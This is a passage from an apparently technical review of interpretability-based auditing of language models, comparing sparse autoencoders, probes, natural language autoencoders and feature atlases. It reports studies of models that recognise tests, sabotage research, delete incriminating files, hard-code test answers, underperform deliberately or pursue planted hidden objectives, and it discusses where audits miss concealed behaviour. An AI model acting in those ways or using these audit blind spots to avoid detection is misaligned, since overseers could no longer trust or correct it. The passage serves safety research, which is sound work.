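| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a negative control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents by the same amount on the 100 synthetic prompts. None of these edits produced a harmful action, so a strong disturbance alone probably did not cause the effect.

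The size of the effect is less certain. The highest rate of harmful actions from any of the 14 directions was 8 to 9 percent, and most of the other directions produced rates between 0 and 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took harmful actions on about 11 percent of the same prompts and in over 40 percent of the research-sabotage scenarios. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain only part of the newer model's improvement.

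Anthropic also checked whether the latents predicted the unedited model's behavior. It took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of the four latents distinguished harmful from harmless answers only slightly better than chance. The latents may contribute to the model's ordinary behavior, but they explain little of it.

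A more complete catalog would probably not have changed the main finding. The latents helped show that something related to fakeness had grown during training. But once the researchers knew what to suppress, directions made from pairs of short prompts worked about as well as the latents. Suppressing one of these directions led the model to delete incriminating files that it had previously refused to delete.

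What the audit did not find makes a better case for more latents. The ranking turned up no latents for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic calls the experiments "far from airtight" and does not treat this result as conclusive. The SAE may have lacked the relevant latent. Even a complete catalog would leave a gap, because the ranking only finds latents whose activity changed between the two versions. If the model had already learned to deceive people by the early version, the relevant latents might have been equally active in both.

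The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

### When auditors know what to look for

Some auditing tasks start with a specific target, such as detecting users who want help with something harmful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with probes on this task, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 labeled prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a harmful instruction.

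The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A single latent could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fit them well but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts, and further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the latents to do better than the probe on new prompts, because they thought a few readable latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

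In one of their checks, a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activation, x, so the SAE had discarded useful information. A more complete dictionary might recover this information, but even a perfect reconstruction would only match the original activation, which a probe can use without a dictionary.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. The dictionary may have lacked the right ones or learned them badly. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect catalog would not give auditors a short rule for detecting it. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAEs a lower priority.

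Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAEs had no consistent advantage, even when the researchers made the tasks harder with few examples, unbalanced examples or wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is in practice. An SAE could therefore become more complete by the usual measure without becoming a better detector.

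*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) also describes a comparison on 500 concepts by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. Four methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including a simple classifier and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and finetuning both worked better than steering with a latent for making a model mention a concept.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, objects that such tests mostly use clean labels and similar data for training and testing, so they may underrate SAEs in real applications. The criticism is fair for many of the tasks, but DeepMind's team changed the prompts between training and testing, and the probe still did better.

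Probes have the advantage when the target is known because the labels guide the search. Training a probe searches all directions in the space for the direction w whose score w · x best separates the labeled examples, where x is the model's activation. An SAE has a fixed set of directions, learned to reconstruct activations from text in general. It also computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks.

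### When auditors do not know what to look for

A probe cannot help an auditor who has no concept to label. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful in this situation. Researchers supplied the concept in the tests that SAEs lost, but many of the tasks where SAEs have done well involve finding an unknown concept. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The answer could be a familiar concept such as surprise, even though the researcher could not have named it beforehand.

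While preparing its data, DeepMind's team found that the latents best at separating harmful from harmless prompts included one for question marks, because all the questions in the original collections were harmless. A probe could have learned to treat questions as harmless. The team removed such patterns before the main comparison, so the SAE improved the data on which the probes then outperformed it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding similar flaws without inspecting latents, by reading the passages to which a probe responded most strongly.

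In both this case and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers compared two sets of activations, ranked the latents by the difference, and read the top of the list rather than the whole catalog. This works with an incomplete catalog as long as it contains some latent related to the difference. A more complete catalog would make that more likely, but it would also add latents unrelated to safety.

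Irrelevant latents are already a practical problem. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson write that Anthropic's researchers usually find a worrying conversation and then look for the latents that matter in it. Even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of latent activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each speaker's whole turn and trained an SAE on the averages. This produced a shorter and less detailed list of features, which was often better for their auditors. A language model rated the averaged latents' descriptions of a turn as more complete than those from ordinary latents 77 percent of the time. However, the averaged latents distinguished the right turn from nine others in only 74 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for ordinary latents.

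*Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) describes a search for behaviors that nobody had planted in models learning to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. SAEs revealed patterns of role-playing, garbled outputs and unexpected changes of language. Summaries written by a language model revealed other behaviors, so neither method could replace the other.

### Tests with planted behaviors

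It is hard to judge how much a tool helps from individual cases, because researchers tend to report the ones that worked. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on the 56 models in *AuditBench*, each of which has a planted behavior. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set. The agent identified the planted behavior 35.5 percent of the time when it could only have ordinary conversations with the model.

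The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. A second language model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the target model continued them outside a conversation format, where it was less likely to hide what it had learned. SAEs helped little with any type of model. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models then falsely reported having faults.

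SAEs did help the agent find one behavior, which was skepticism of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one model with this behavior, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's latents for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two of the tools that used a second language model to write prompts.

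The failures are more informative about completeness. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The agent saw a directly relevant SAE latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more complete catalog would not have helped, since the latent was already there. A better agent might have used it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

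The behavioral test was the better main test, as in newborn screening, but it will not always be. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which testers who could only observe behavior failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

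### Describing activations in text

Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in May 2026, do without a list of latents. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy reads an activation h and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The other reads only the description and produces a reconstruction ĥ. Researchers train the two together to reduce

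‖h − ĥ‖²

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training two copies of a language model to minimize the same reconstruction error as an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse code. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the descriptions can become garbled text that only the second copy, which does the reconstruction, can use. The finished systems explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The paper presents them as easier to use than SAEs, whose outputs still need interpreting.

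In the hidden-objective audit, agents with this tool found the objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found one that identified the behavior as a known bias of reward models. The researchers trained the tool and the SAE on the same kind of generic text and at the same layer, so the comparison suggests that the activations contained the crucial information but the SAE had no latent for it.

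However, the copy that writes the descriptions might have recognized only a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied the rest from memory. It started out as the altered Haiku model, so it had learned about the Oxford study itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could, in principle, infer more than an activation contains, and they interpret their result as drawing out knowledge the model already had. Where the answer came from may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular moment.

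The tool's results also depend on which layer researchers train it on. When they trained it on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Even a complete catalog of that layer's features might have lacked the key entry on reward models.

Natural language autoencoders' descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, as were statements that recurred over several tokens. An SAE is less prone to this error because each latent comes from a simple calculation on the activation, although the latent's label can still be wrong. Natural language autoencoders are also slow. They generate about 500 tokens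 for every activation, so describing every token is impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Still, the descriptions have helped explain behavior that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model had come to represent the user as a non-native English speaker, often well before the text gave any reason to do so. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. That discovery supports the explanation even if some of the descriptions were wrong.

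### The reference feature atlas

An auditor who trains a new SAE for every model has to label its latents from scratch each time. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a shared catalog instead. They train a single dictionary of 65,536 latents on four models at once, so that each latent has the same number in all four. To examine a fifth model, they run all five on the same text. They then fit a decoder D that predicts the new model's activation h from z, the list of latent strengths computed from the other four. What the prediction misses is the residual:

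r = h − Dz

They train a second, smaller SAE on the residuals to find what is unusual about the new model.

Wu and Che built two atlases, one without Mistral 7B and one without Qwen2.5 7B, then planted three objectives in each omitted model. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and mention the Flying Spaghetti Monster in answers. Wu and Che ranked the second SAE's latents by how much more active each was when the model pursued the objective than when it gave ordinary answers. In all six runs, three for each model, a latent for the planted objective ranked first. On Mistral, the best match from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th, and the best match from a dictionary shared by two models ranked 9th. Wu and Che did not make this comparison on Qwen.

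None of the winning latents were among the 65,536 in the atlas, because they all came from the second SAE. Wu and Che trained that SAE on answers in which the model was already pursuing the objective. An auditor with such answers could see Lunaria Mousse in the text, so the test shows that the method can locate an objective inside the model but not that it can discover one nobody has noticed. The method's advantage over the others is also smaller than it looks, because an auditor who read the top dozen latents from any of the methods would have found the objective.

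The atlas left 59 percent of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73 percent in Qwen. Qwen's figure was 53 percent when it was one of the four models used to build the atlas, so part of the unexplained variance came from leaving it out. A more complete atlas would leave a smaller residual to search. But this method relies on the atlas missing whatever is wrong with the new model. If the four reference models had the same objective, the atlas could explain it, and it would not appear in the residual. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all the reference models share counts as normal. If several developers trained their models in similar ways and all the models learned to mislead users, an auditor who looked only for what was unusual about one of them would miss the deception.

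### What planted behaviors can show

An audit's success at finding planted behaviors depends on how researchers planted them. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviors from documents. It was 22.2 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that develops a harmful behavior during normal training.

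Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations, while a behavior that emerges throughout training may be more spread out. Researchers also usually have a copy of the model from before they planted the behavior, which made Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons possible.

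The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden harmful behavior, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. If it were equally good at finding behaviors that arise on their own, a clean result would reduce the 10 percent to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3 percent

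If a tool finds only 20 percent of the behaviors it is meant to detect, a clean result would reduce a 10 percent probability of a hidden behavior to about 8 percent. Failures on planted behaviors are easier to interpret than successes, because a tool that misses these easier cases will probably miss harder ones too, while a tool that finds them may not do as well elsewhere.

Unplanted behaviors also provide some evidence, but usually someone had already noticed something odd. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering in Russian, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was saying that it was being tested. Wu and Che came closer to an open search when they looked for what was unusual about the original Qwen model on political topics. They found latents for emergency powers and for suspending news media during unrest. When they suppressed a direction built from such latents, the share of answers that framed social issues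 in terms of law and order fell from 100 to 42 percent. But they had chosen politics as the subject, and they describe the result as a difference from the four reference models, not a fault in Qwen.
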